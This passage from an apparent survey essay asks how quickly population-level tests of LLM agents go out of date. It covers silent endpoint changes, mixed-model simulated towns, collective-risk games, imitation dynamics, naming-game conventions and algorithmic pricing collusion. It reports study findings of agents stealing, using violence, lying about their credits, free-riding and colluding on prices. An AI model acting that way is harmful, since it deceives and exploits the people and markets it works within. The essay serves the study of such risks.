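Activity also rose and fell quickly. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that the number of agents active on Moltbook each day grew from about 200 to over 15,000 by early February, and that 92.7% of agents dropped out within a 40-day window. Later, only a few tens of new agents became active each day. Test results from Moltbook's first days would have gone out of date almost at once, but results from after growth slowed might have stayed valid much longer. Moltbook is an extreme case, because posting there is a side activity for agents that have other jobs. The owner of a booking agent has more reason to keep it running.

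### Changes behind an unchanged name

Operators that never switch models can still end up with a different one. Agents usually reach a model through an endpoint, an online address that accepts text and returns the model's response. According to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), the provider that runs the endpoint may train the model further, change its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every request), store its weights less precisely to save memory, or substitute a model trained to imitate it.

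The problem became widely known in 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of the models behind ChatGPT and found that performance on some tasks had changed greatly. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) looked for such changes systematically. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The researchers sent each endpoint a request every hour and recorded these probabilities for one token of the response. A shift well beyond the usual noise suggests that something behind the endpoint has changed.

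They watched 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes at 29 of them (15%). That is a little under 0.6 suspected changes per endpoint a year, if they watched every endpoint for the whole period. They asked two of the providers about the changes, and neither would give details, but one, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and users might expect to be stable. This doesn't necessarily mean that open models change more often, because the method only works where the endpoint reveals its probabilities, and providers of closed models may reveal them less often. A shift in probabilities means that testers can no longer assume the model they tested is the one in use, but it doesn't prove that the model has become more or less likely to hoard, leak or lie.

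For a population test, an unannounced change to a model amounts to replacing every agent that runs on it. In the original booking test, four of the six agents ran on one model. If all four use the same endpoint and the provider replaces the model behind it, two thirds of the market is new, but the operator's list of agents does not change.

### Five simulated towns

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the mix of models matters by running five copies of a simulated town for 15 days, each with ten agents. Four towns each ran on a single model. The fifth mixed three Gemini 3 Flash agents, three Grok 4.1 Fast agents, two GPT-5-mini agents and two Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents. All five towns had the same roles, rules, tools and starting resources, and every agent began with an empty memory. Agents needed credits to recharge their energy, and died if it ran out. They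 could vote on laws, including one to remove an agent. The rules banned theft, violence, arson and deception.

The table shows the number of survivors in each single-model town and the percentage of agents' actions that were violations (successful punches, thefts or acts of arson).

| Model | Survivors, own town | Violations, own town (%) | Violations, mixed town (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 0.04 |
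| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The agents in the all-Grok town wiped themselves out within four days. In the mixed town, Grok agents broke the rules about a tenth as often. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the well-behaved majority restrained them. That is possible, but the mixed town still had 237 violations in all, so it was hardly peaceful. The Grok agents may instead have broken fewer rules because they had fewer other Grok agents to fight. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but under either one, the all-Grok town's violation rate was a poor forecast of how Grok agents would behave in the mixed town.

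The increase for Claude is much weaker evidence. It consists of three violations in 8,168 actions, all by the same agent, so they may all come from a single episode.

A model's average also hides large differences between its agents. Two of the three Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 violations. The third committed three, although its role was to stir up productive conflict. It also acted far less, taking about 500 actions (calculated from its rate), while the other two each took well over 1,000.

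Survival changed as well. Only three of the mixed town's ten agents were alive at the end. Five of the ten ran on Claude or Gemini, so at least two of those five died, even though no agents died in the all-Claude and all-Gemini towns.

Whether agents behaved better or worse in the mixed town depended on what the researchers counted. They checked claims of poverty against the town's credit records and found 18 cases in the Claude town of agents begging for credits while they still had some. In the mixed town, they confirmed 12 deceptions of all kinds, none by a Claude agent. Claude agents were therefore slightly more violent in the mixed town than in their own but, judging by the confirmed cases, more honest. Gemini agents broke the rules less often in the mixed town but deceived more. Three of them accounted for 10 of the 12 deceptions there, compared with five confirmed cases among all ten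 agents in the Gemini town. These counts are lower bounds, and the model that searched for deceptions was a Gemini model, which may have missed some in the Gemini town.

The figures come from one representative run per town. Akkil and colleagues ran each set-up several times and saw the same overall pattern, but the exact numbers varied. They used cheaper models than the companies' best. The instructions probably increased the violence, because they told agents that punching or intimidating others would restore their "influence", though they also warned that physical violence was criminal. All ten agents in the mixed town arrived together and no agent joined any town later, so the experiment measures the effect of a different mix of agents, not of a newcomer entering a settled group.

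The May 2026 paper will soon be difficult to replicate exactly because OpenAI will shut down GPT-5-mini and other models on 11 December.

A smaller experiment also found that an agent's behaviour depends on which models it interacts with, and that this effect varies with how the agents are connected. In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2025) had eight agents play a game in which an agent that cooperates gives up a little to benefit its neighbours more. When the agents started in a tightly clustered network, Gemma3 cooperated 19% of the time among its own copies and 44% in a mixed group. In a randomly connected network, the rates were 76% and 81%. Phi3 was slightly less cooperative in mixed groups on every network. These are small, older models, so the percentages are a poor guide to how current agents would behave.

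### Two units short

In a town with 120 tools, it is hard to trace why a group failed. A simpler game makes this possible. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, gave six players 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player privately pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool and then sees what the others paid. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys all savings with probability $p$. A player who has paid $x_i$ in total can therefore expect

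$$u_i=\begin{cases}40-x_i & \text{if the pool reaches } 120,\\ (1-p)(40-x_i) & \text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

An equal share of the target is 20 units, or 2 per round. If everyone contributes that share, each player keeps 20 units, while players in a group that contributes nothing can expect to keep $40(1-p)$ each. Reaching the target is therefore worthwhile only when $p$ is above one half.

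The researchers tested five models of the kind that companies might deploy in large numbers. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed 2 units almost every time, and groups of six always reached the target. Qwen3-235B typically contributed 2 units for nine rounds and then nothing, and its groups almost never reached it.

Suppose a group has one Qwen agent and five Gemini agents, and each pays 2 per round for nine rounds. The pool then holds $9\times12=108$. In the last round, the Gemini agents pay 2 each and the Qwen agent pays nothing, so the pool ends at 118, two units short of the target. If $p=0.9$, that shortfall cuts a Gemini agent's expected payoff from 20 to 2. When the pool stood at 108 before the last round, Qwen agents paid nothing in 92% of cases, and Gemini agents in 0.1%.

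The table shows the percentage of games in which a group of five residents and one newcomer reached the target. Each mixed-group figure comes from 30 games and each single-model figure from 60, spread evenly over risks of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9.

| Five residents | Six of the same | + Haiku | + Gemini | + Luna | + Qwen | + Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | – | 100 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
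| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 100 | 100 | – | 100 | 37 | 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 | 53 | 90 | – | 30 | 77 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0 | 23 | 0 | 3 | – | 83 |
| Grok 4.20 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | – |

Adding one Qwen agent made most games fail among Gemini agents but did no harm among Claude Haiku agents. Haiku agents usually pay slightly more than their share, which is wasteful when they play among themselves but makes up for a partner that drops out. Gemini agents pay exactly enough, so they have no surplus to cover the loss. With two Qwen agents instead of one, Gemini groups failed all 30 games.

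A newcomer can also help a failing group succeed. One Grok agent, which contributes far more than its share, raised Qwen groups from no successes to 25 out of 30. A Gemini agent did not improve their results, despite its perfect record.

When a Claude Haiku agent joined Luna groups, their success rate fell from 78% to 53%, even though Haiku-only groups succeeded every time. Luna agents contribute in the last round when their own 2 units are essential, but skip it about half the time when the other players could reach the target without them. If several skip at once, the group fails. Luna-only groups that entered the last round exactly on pace succeeded in 92% of games, compared with only 27% for those slightly ahead of pace. A Haiku agent's extra contributions tend to put the group ahead, which probably explains the failures. Huynh and colleagues did not test this explanation for the mixed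 groups, and with 30 games the size of the drop is somewhat uncertain.

The same model can behave differently as a newcomer if its prompt changes. The original instructions hinted twice at an equal split. Deleting those hints raised the average Qwen agent's total payment in groups of its own copies from 18.4 to 34.7 units, and the groups began to reach the target. An operator that changes only a few words of its agents' instructions may therefore need to treat the agents as untested.

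A group can also reach the target but earn little. Groups of Grok agents never missed it, but they contributed so much that each agent kept only 5 units on average. At a risk of 0.1, a group that misses the target may even earn more than one that reaches it.

### Which newcomer spreads

A single newcomer may leave, or others may copy it. For each of the three risk levels, Huynh and colleagues calculated the chance that a newcomer takes over a whole population if agents tend to imitate whoever earns more. The following comparison is between two newcomers to a Claude Haiku population at a risk of 0.9, where missing the target is expensive.

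| | GPT-5.6 Luna enters | Grok 4.20 enters |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer's expected payoff | 21.0 | 14.8 |
| Residents' payoff beside it | 18.6 | 18.9 |
| Residents' payoff among themselves | 18.9 | 18.9 |
| Chance of takeover, 6 agents | 0.91 | $1.5\times10^{-25}$ |
| Chance of takeover, 30 agents | 0.89 | $5.4\times10^{-153}$ |

Everyone in a group faces the same pool and the same catastrophe, so whoever pays less earns more. Luna pays less than Haiku, and Grok pays more. In the calculation, an agent compares itself with another agent chosen at random and copies it with probability $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$, where $\Delta$ is how much more the other agent earns. The Luna newcomer earns 2.4 units more than a Haiku agent, so a Haiku agent that compares itself with the newcomer copies it with probability 0.92. The Grok newcomer earns 4.1 units less, so the probability of copying it is below 0.02.

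To take over, a newcomer has to keep its advantage as its numbers grow. If $f_A(i)$ and $f_B(i)$ are the payoffs of newcomers and residents when there are $i$ newcomers in a population of six, the chance of takeover is

$$\rho=\left(1+\sum_{j=1}^{5}\prod_{i=1}^{j}e^{-(f_A(i)-f_B(i))}\right)^{-1}.$$

For Luna, the five gaps are 2.40, 3.00, 2.66, 1.36 and 1.77, all in its favour. The sum in the formula for $\rho$ is about 0.096, so Luna's chance of taking over is $\rho\approx1/1.096\approx0.91$, compared with one in six for a newcomer that earned as much as the residents. Grok trails the residents at every step, and its chance of taking over is practically zero.

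The takeover lowers this population's expected earnings. With one Luna agent, the Haiku agents earn nearly as much as before. With four, the group often misses the target, so expected earnings are only 10.1 units for each of the two remaining Haiku agents and 11.4 for each Luna agent. An all-Luna population has expected earnings of 16.4 units per agent, compared with 18.9 for the original Haiku population. At a risk of 0.1, Luna is even more likely to take over, with a chance of 0.98 among six agents, but expected earnings rise slightly, from 19.0 units to 19.7, because the target isn't worth reaching at that risk.

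The payoffs beside a newcomer are averages over only ten games, and the takeover chances have no uncertainty ranges. A figure like $10^{-153}$ means only that takeover doesn't happen in the model. The copying rule is an assumption, and whether real operators imitate successful rivals this way is a question about co-adaptation. But the example shows why the timing of a retest matters. Right after Luna's arrival, Haiku groups still reached the target in 97% of games across the three risk levels. With two Luna agents the figure was 83%, and it fell to 73%, 60% and 53% as their number grew.

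### Judging a newcomer in advance

In the collective-risk game, 14 of the 20 combinations of residents and newcomer changed the success rate by three percentage points or less. Five changed it by more than 20 points, three downwards and two upwards. A newcomer therefore does not always make a population test out of date, although success rates that start at 0% or 100% can hide smaller effects.

The newcomer's own success rate would not have identified those five. Qwen failed alone but was harmless among Haiku agents, while Haiku succeeded alone but was harmful among Luna agents. A full record of the solo games would have helped more than their score, because it shows Qwen skipping the last round. Anyone who also knew that Gemini groups finish with no margin could have predicted the result. That prediction takes only a little arithmetic in a game with three possible moves, but in a town or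 a booking market there may be no single number that measures the group's margin.

The most worrying newcomers are therefore those that remove something the group depends on, especially when the group has little to spare. In the booking market, an agent that holds tables for an hour before confirming might go unnoticed on a quiet Tuesday but set off a rush of early bookings on a full Friday. The most direct test is to rerun the tested market with one agent replaced by the newcomer, on both quiet and busy days. Testers should then replace several more, since one Luna agent among five Haiku agents looked almost harmless.

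## What happens when agents adapt to one another?

Once the booking agents share a market, each of them is part of the conditions that the others face. The takeover calculation for the collective-risk game assumed one way of responding to this, which was to copy whoever earns more. In practice, a population can adapt by three routes:

- Agents adjust within an interaction. When tables go fast on a Friday evening, an agent reserves sooner that same evening.
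- Agents learn across interactions. An agent stores the lesson, or its developer retrains the model, and the following Friday it starts early.
- People switch. Customers leave agents that come back without a table, and developers copy the instructions of agents that succeed.

A one-day simulation in which a fixed set of agents start with empty memories can cover only the first route. Switching is easy to overlook because it changes the market even if no agent learns anything.

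### When a forecast changes what it forecasts

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a theory of this kind of feedback. In one example, a bank predicts that a loan applicant is likely to default, so it charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. When the bank retrains its model, it uses data that the previous model helped to create.

Let $\theta$ be the model's parameters, $D(\theta)$ the distribution of data that results from deploying the model, and $\ell(Z;\theta)$ its error on a data point $Z$. A model $\theta^*$ is at a stable point if retraining it on the data that it brings about would return the same model:

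$$\theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta^*)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ measures how far the data move when the model changes by one unit. It is unrelated to the acceptable error in the definition of shelf life. The constant $\gamma$ is a lower limit on the curvature of the error function, and $\beta$ is an upper limit on how fast its slope changes. For the squared error of a single forecast, both equal 2, so the condition becomes $\varepsilon<1$, which means that a one-point change in the forecast must move the outcome by less than one point.

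Suppose a booking service forecasts the share of Friday's tables that will be gone by noon. (The figures are invented.) Without a forecast, the share would be 20%. Customers who see a high forecast book earlier, and each percentage point in the forecast adds half a point to the outcome. Retraining then gives

$$\theta_{t+1}=0.2+0.5\,\theta_t .$$

The forecast starts at 20% and rises with each round of retraining to 30%, 35%, 37.5% and so on, levelling off at 40%. After five rounds it is within one percentage point of that level. Testers who measured the market before the forecast went live would have reported half the eventual figure.

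The share takes longer to settle when feedback is stronger. If the share without a forecast were 4% and each percentage point in the forecast added 0.9 points, the share would again settle at 40%, but it would take 35 rounds to get within one percentage point of that level.

Now suppose that customers avoid crowds, an example adapted from the paper. If the service forecasts that at least half of the tables will be taken, everybody stays away, and otherwise everybody comes. A forecast of 0 fills the restaurant, so retraining produces a forecast of 1, which empties it and brings the next forecast back to 0. The forecasts never settle, because a tiny change around one half switches the restaurant from full to empty. A one-week test would find a full restaurant or an empty one, depending on the week.

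Breaking the condition doesn't always lead to such swings. It removes the guarantee that retraining will converge, according to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), but retraining may converge anyway.

### More learners, less stability

The bank in the original theory is alone. Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, consider several learners whose data depend on everyone's decisions, such as ride-hailing companies that set prices from demand forecasts while passengers compare apps. If $r_i$ is learner $i$'s version of the ratio $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, retraining converges to a unique stable point when

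$$\rho=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i^2}<1,$$

and each round multiplies the remaining distance to that point by at most $\rho$.

Because of the sum, $\rho$ rises as agents join a market, even if no single agent becomes more reactive. Suppose each booking agent has a ratio of 0.3, which doesn't change as others join. With six agents, $\rho$ is about 0.73, and 15 rounds of retraining are enough to remove 99% of the distance. With eleven, $\rho$ is 0.995, and the same guarantee needs more than 900 rounds. With twelve, $\rho$ exceeds 1 and there is no guarantee. A test with six agents would therefore be weak evidence of whether a market of twelve settles down.

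*Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) proves that adaptation can be chaotic, not just slow. In its model, several learners predict the same outcome, as hedge funds do when they predict a price that their own trades will move. The learners converge if they update cautiously enough given their combined influence on the outcome. But for any fixed speed of updating, the system can become chaotic once that influence is large enough, and in some settings adding more learners is enough to cause this. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow exponentially, so two simulations that start from almost identical snapshots soon diverge, and a more accurate snapshot would extend the forecast only a little.

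These theorems concern learners that minimise well-behaved error functions or follow one specific update rule. A language-model agent that writes itself a note after an evening of poor results does neither. The theory is useful for showing that we should ask how strongly the agents react and how many there are, but we cannot use it to predict whether a particular booking market will settle.

### Users who copy the winners

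*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of switching. The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to devise strategies for three games. They instructed the models to be either Collective, using words such as "altruistic" and "prosocial", or Selfish, using words such as "opportunistic" and "self-interested". Each model first described a strategy in plain language, then wrote it in Python. The researchers collected 512 strategies for every combination of model, attitude and game, 9,216 in all. A strategy can react to earlier rounds of the same game, but its code never changes, so no agent learns from one game to the next.

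In the public goods game, each player has one unit per round to contribute or keep. The game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among all players. With $n_c$ contributors in a group of $n$, a contributor earns $2n_c/n$ and a free rider earns $2n_c/n+1$. Everyone earns 2 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. The second game is a collective-risk game in which everyone receives a benefit if at least half of the group contributes. In the third, players harvest from a common stock that regrows unless they take too much.

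The simulation has 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. In every generation, they play in random groups of 4 or 64, then copy one another's model and attitude by the same rule as in the takeover calculation. Occasional random changes keep every combination available. The table shows averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations in each of 100 runs. Welfare is the group's total earnings on a scale from the worst possible result (0%) to the best (100%).

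| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In large groups, Selfish users took over in all three games and welfare was low. Small groups did better, particularly with the common resource. Willis and colleagues think this is probably because a small group sometimes consists entirely of Collective users, who then earn enough for others to copy them.

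Payoffs in the public goods game show why group size matters so much. In groups of four, Gemini's Collective strategies are on average closest to the rule "contribute only if all three others contributed last time". A free rider among three players who follow this rule earns 2.5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 19, or 21.5 in total, whereas four players who all follow it earn 40 each. In a group of 64, a typical Collective strategy from Claude or GPT keeps contributing as long as about half of the others do, so a lone free rider goes unpunished and earns 59.4, compared with 39.4 for everyone else.

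The same game shows how a population can pass its test and then fail through selection. Take groups of 64 in which 90% of users have agents that contribute as long as at least half of the group does, and 10% have agents that never contribute. Testers who measured this mixture would find welfare of 90%, and more runs would only confirm it. Now let users copy each other by the study's rule. A free rider earns about 0.97 more per round than a contributor, which is 0.33 on the study's scale from lowest to highest possible earnings. A contributor who meets a free rider therefore switches with probability $1/(1+e^{-0.33})\approx0.58$, while a free rider who meets a contributor switches with probability 0.42. If $s$ is the share of free riders, it grows on average by

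$$\Delta s\approx0.16\,s(1-s)$$

per generation. After five generations, welfare is about 81%, and after ten it is 65%. After 14, free riders make up half of the population, the remaining contributors stop contributing, and welfare falls to almost nothing. (This calculation ignores chance differences between groups.) No agent has changed its strategy at any point.

Varying the mixture directly produced a similarly sharp drop. Welfare in the public goods game collapsed for both Claude and GPT when the share of Collective strategies fell to around 40%. With Gemini, welfare stayed good even in groups made up entirely of Selfish strategies, because its Selfish strategies cooperate more than the other models' do. But in groups of 64, imitation favoured Selfish GPT users, who ended up as 65% of the population, compared with 16% for Selfish Gemini users. Testing Gemini alone would have given reassuring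 results without revealing this shift.

Letting each agent play 16 games per generation instead of four hardly changed the results. Making users more or less responsive to earnings changed the final shares, but larger groups remained at greater risk. The bigger uncertainty is whether real users behave like the simulated ones, who know what others earn, have no brand loyalty and pay nothing to switch. In a booking market, customers may notice only that their agent gets them a table, not that it hoards. That would make copying harder to observe but not necessarily weaker. Willis and colleagues present their results as an indication of risks and make no claim about how long a generation would last in a real deployment.

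### Conventions that hold until they flip

Selection works through differences in earnings. Agents can also settle on a common habit when several habits would work equally well if everyone followed the same one. For instance, it may not matter whether booking agents release unwanted tables at four o'clock or at five, but they all benefit from knowing which time to expect.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied such habits with the naming game. Two agents, drawn at random from a population of 24, each pick a letter from a list of ten. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five interactions, and its instructions don't mention that it is part of a population. With three of the four models tested, the whole population used the same letter by round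 15. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Populations of 200 also reached agreement.

Testing agents individually would not have predicted which letter a population would tend to settle on. When Llama 3.1 agents chose between Q and M, they picked M 50.8% of the time in their first interaction and 48.7% in their second, neither significantly different from an even split. By the third interaction they picked M 56.3% of the time, because they reacted differently to equivalent histories of success and failure depending on which letter was involved. Populations then settled on M more often than on Q. A test that stopped after two interactions per agent would have missed this preference.

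Once a population had agreed on a letter, the researchers added agents that always used the other one. The number needed to convert everyone else depended on the model and on which letter the population had started with. For Llama 3, 2% was enough to overturn agreement on the less favoured letter, or one agent in a population of 48. For Llama 2, it took as much as 67%. Human groups in a comparable experiment switched at 25%. Llama 3.1 populations that started out agreeing on the less favoured letter abandoned it even when no agents were added.

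An operator who tests a population of agents that has already agreed on something can't assume the agreement is robust. Two populations may look equally settled during a test, although one would keep its agreement against a large group of dissenters and the other would change after one newcomer joined, or even if nobody joined.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, dispute that these conventions emerged spontaneously. They argue that the simulation's code makes agreement more likely, because after a match it deletes every other word from an agent's list. They also suspect that the models know the game from their training data. When they described the set-up to 14 models and asked about it, most recognised a coordination game and knew that repeating a successful choice was the best move, though fewer could predict that everyone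 would converge. The models may therefore have been repeating what they had learned from the research literature.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that the word-list rule is a standard part of the naming game and explains only how a pair agrees, not how many pairs with different words end up with the same one. When they asked the models follow-up questions, every model assumed it was playing against a single partner. If each agent had stuck with its first successful word, as the models recommended, different pairs would have kept different words and the population would never have agreed. A memorised script also would not explain why a minority can overturn an established convention, or why Llama 3.1 populations drop one unprompted. The reply accepts that training-data contamination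 is a real problem for this kind of research.

The reply is convincing on the switching results, which matter most for a population test. Whether agents coordinate because of their training data or their recent experience makes little difference to a market operator, since deployed copies of the same models were trained on the same data. The objection is more serious for anyone who wants to apply the numbers elsewhere. A booking market doesn't look like a textbook game and may not have a rule that shortens lists of options, so neither the 15 rounds nor the 2% should be expected there.

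Later work shows that agents converge on conventions at different speeds. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), agents interacted on networks. The typical run was down to three or fewer conventions after about 200 rounds, but only a minority of runs reached a single one in that early phase. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) points out that earlier experiments had never measured how large a minority must be to convert the rest of a network. This gap matters because real agents mostly deal with some partners more than others.

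### A million periods to collusion

Some collective outcomes take far longer to appear. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues let simulated sellers set prices with Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of how valuable each price is, given earlier prices, and updates it by trial and error. The sellers could not communicate and nobody told them to collude, but they ended up charging above competitive prices. According to *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), reaching this outcome takes hundreds of thousands of periods, and about a million in the standard set-up.

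Testers who stopped after 10,000 of the million periods would have seen sellers still trying out prices. If the sellers changed prices once a minute, all of them would take almost two years. A simulation can run through the periods much faster, but testers need to know to run it that long.

Running a test for longer can also reverse its result. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) analyses sellers whose algorithms ignore past prices. Their collusion persists for a while but is certain to break down in the long run if the algorithms keep experimenting enough. A short test would therefore show high prices and a very long one competitive prices, and both results would be accurate for the length of the test.

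Agents built on language models don't need a million periods to reach prices above the competitive level. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that they do so quickly and without being instructed to, and that innocuous-looking phrases in their prompts strongly affect how high the prices go. The Q-learning figure is therefore a reason to distrust short tests, but it doesn't estimate how long booking agents would take. Even for pricing software, *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports little evidence that companies use Q-learning much, and that collusion learned in one environment can break down when the algorithms move to another.

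*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) does cite some evidence from a real market, a study of German petrol stations in places with two competing firms. Profit margins rose after both firms had adopted pricing software but not when only one had, so a trial with one adopter would have missed this increase.

### Could a longer test find the end state?

If adaptation reaches a stable state, testers could run the simulation until then and report the result for that state. Some evidence suggests this could work. Most naming-game populations agreed within 15 rounds, the imitation study's populations ended up fluctuating around a typical mixture, and retraining converges when reactions are mild. In the example with 90% contributors, simulating 20 generations of copying would have revealed the collapse before launch. A result for the end state should also stay valid longer than one for the starting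 mixture, because the adaptation has already happened.

This works only if the simulation includes the kind of adaptation that will take place. Running the booking market for a thousand days with a fixed list of agents would show what the agents learn, but not what happens when customers leave. To capture that, testers would have to model how people choose among agents, which they probably understand less well than the agents themselves.

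Testers also can't easily tell when a population has finished adapting. An outcome that stays the same for a long time may still be temporary, like the less favoured letter among Llama 3.1 agents or the collusion that dissolves. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) describes competition between words in Llama 3.1 populations as metastable, meaning that a state can last a long time before another replaces it. Testers can check for this by disturbing a settled population, for instance by adding a few agents that stick to a different habit, and seeing whether the population returns to its earlier state.

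Some populations keep changing, but their long-run average may still be predictable. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) covers learners whose average error approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. If every learner has this property, the mixture of all the states they pass through is approximately stable, even if no single state is. That would help an operator who cares about the average number of hoarded tables over a year, but not one who has to prevent a single disastrous weekend. It is unknown whether language-model agents have this property.

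If a population can end up in several states, one long run reaches only one of them. Twenty shorter runs from different starting mixtures of agents may be more informative, because they can show whether the deployed market is close to a boundary between a good outcome and a bad one. An end state is also final only for the agents in the simulation. For example, Claude Haiku groups in the collective-risk game had nothing left to adapt to until a Luna agent joined that contributed less and earned more.

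## How fast does a test result go stale?

Nobody has established a general rate, and no published study appears to have tested a population of agents, deployed it, and measured how long the result stayed valid. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026), which repeatedly samples posts from a live agent feed, notes a practical gap in measuring collective change as it happens, using a schedule and controls fixed in advance.

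There is no rule of thumb for AI evidence in general either. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) audited 40 records of research and found that the newest model named in a record was typically about nine months old when the record appeared. The audit does not conclude that performance decays at a predictable rate. It notes that a 500-day-old study can still be right about what it measured, and that a benchmark can be misleading after only 20 days.

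### The two closest measurements

*Reliability of AI Agents* comes closest, although it followed one agent and not a population. The agent, Zara, conducts live job interviews by video for the recruitment firm micro1. Reviewers scored 2,611 of its interviews between March and August 2026, in 14 roughly fortnightly batches. From the movement between batches, the researchers estimated how uncertain micro1 would become about Zara's quality if it stopped checking. After $h$ weeks, the variance of its forecast is

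$$P+qh,$$

where $P$ is the uncertainty left after the last batch and $q$ is what a week of unexplained movement adds. The typical error therefore reaches a size $D$ after $(D^2-P)/q$ weeks. For $D$ the researchers took 0.20 standard deviations, the largest change they had seen around a software release, and got about five weeks. The data are compatible with anything from 1 to 21 weeks.

An error of 0.20 becomes typical after five weeks. Putting the paper's figures into the formula gives only about one week for an operator who wants to be 95% sure of staying within that error. Tolerating twice the error would make either period roughly four times as long or more, because random movements partly cancel, so the typical error grows with the square root of time.

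The other measurement covers a longer period but has fewer points. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had language models from five providers decide whether to invest in start-ups, and how much, when the founders differed only in name and university. In all three runs of the audit, over 13 months, founders from elite universities received more money. But of the four models audited in September 2025, only one was still available to Facchini under its old name a year later. Its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size. The successors of the other models also favored these founders, but to different degrees, and in one case the preference had shifted from how much to invest to whether to invest at all.

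The finding that these models favour elite founders therefore held for at least 13 months, but the measured size of the preference did not. Facchini declines to say how long an audit stays valid. The measurements were a year apart, so the shift could have taken a day or the whole year.

### Gradual, sudden or not at all

The simplest assumption is that a result gets steadily worse, which was roughly true for most of the memory designs Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested.

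*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) compared different curves for how single agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer. If each step succeeds with probability $r$, a task of $H$ steps succeeds with probability $r^H$. This geometric curve fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success stayed nearly perfect up to some length and then collapsed.

A collapse of this kind is hard to predict. On a task in which agents follow a hidden chain of links, Qwen2.5-72B always succeeded with two or four steps and succeeded 87% of the time with eight. Extending the geometric curve from there gives $0.87^2\approx76\%$ for 16 steps, but the measured rate was 13%. The study shows that both shapes occur, but it tested old models and counted steps within one task rather than time since a test, so its numbers don't show how long a test result stays valid.

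Zara's overall quality changed in jumps. One came with a release in April and another around the releases of late July. The largest came in late May, and nothing in the change log explains it. It may have come from an unlogged change, a vendor updating the model behind a fixed name, or a different mix of candidates. After accounting for these jumps, the researchers could not detect any remaining drift.

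The five-week figure treats this movement as a steady diffusion, but the same data can also be described as occasional jumps. Suppose that unlogged jumps as large as the one in May (0.34 standard deviations) arrive at random, about once in 20 weeks. The chance that none has occurred after five weeks is then $e^{-5/20}\approx78\%$, in which case the result is as accurate as when it was new. There is a 22% chance that it is wrong by more than any release had changed it. The rate of one jump in 20 weeks is very uncertain because it is based on a single jump. The difference still matters in practice, because an operator can allow for slow drift with a safety margin but has to notice a jump.

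*The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) describes the decay of AI evidence as frequently discontinuous and often non-monotone, meaning that it can reverse, but keeps an exponential curve as a heuristic. Such a curve can still describe sudden failures across many results. If each result fails at a random time, the share still valid falls along a smooth exponential curve.

Zara's severe failures rose from an estimated 2.8% of interviews in late March to 6.3% in early May, then fell to 2.5% by August. For an operator who tolerates an error of one percentage point, the March figure was stale in May and accurate again in August. Anyone who compared only March with August would have concluded that the March figure never went stale.

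Some results show no decay. The violation rate was flat with the short-term memory, and it would stay flat as long as the agent kept that memory design and nothing else changed.

### Why a group's result can age faster than an agent's

A little arithmetic shows why population tests are especially exposed to newcomers. Suppose that newcomers replace a share $e$ of the agents, and that agents meet in random groups of $k$. A group consists entirely of tested agents only if each member is one, which has probability $(1-e)^k$. The share of groups with at least one newcomer is therefore

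$$A=1-(1-e)^k .$$

If newcomers replace 5% of the agents, they turn up in 26.5% of groups of six and 64% of groups of 20.

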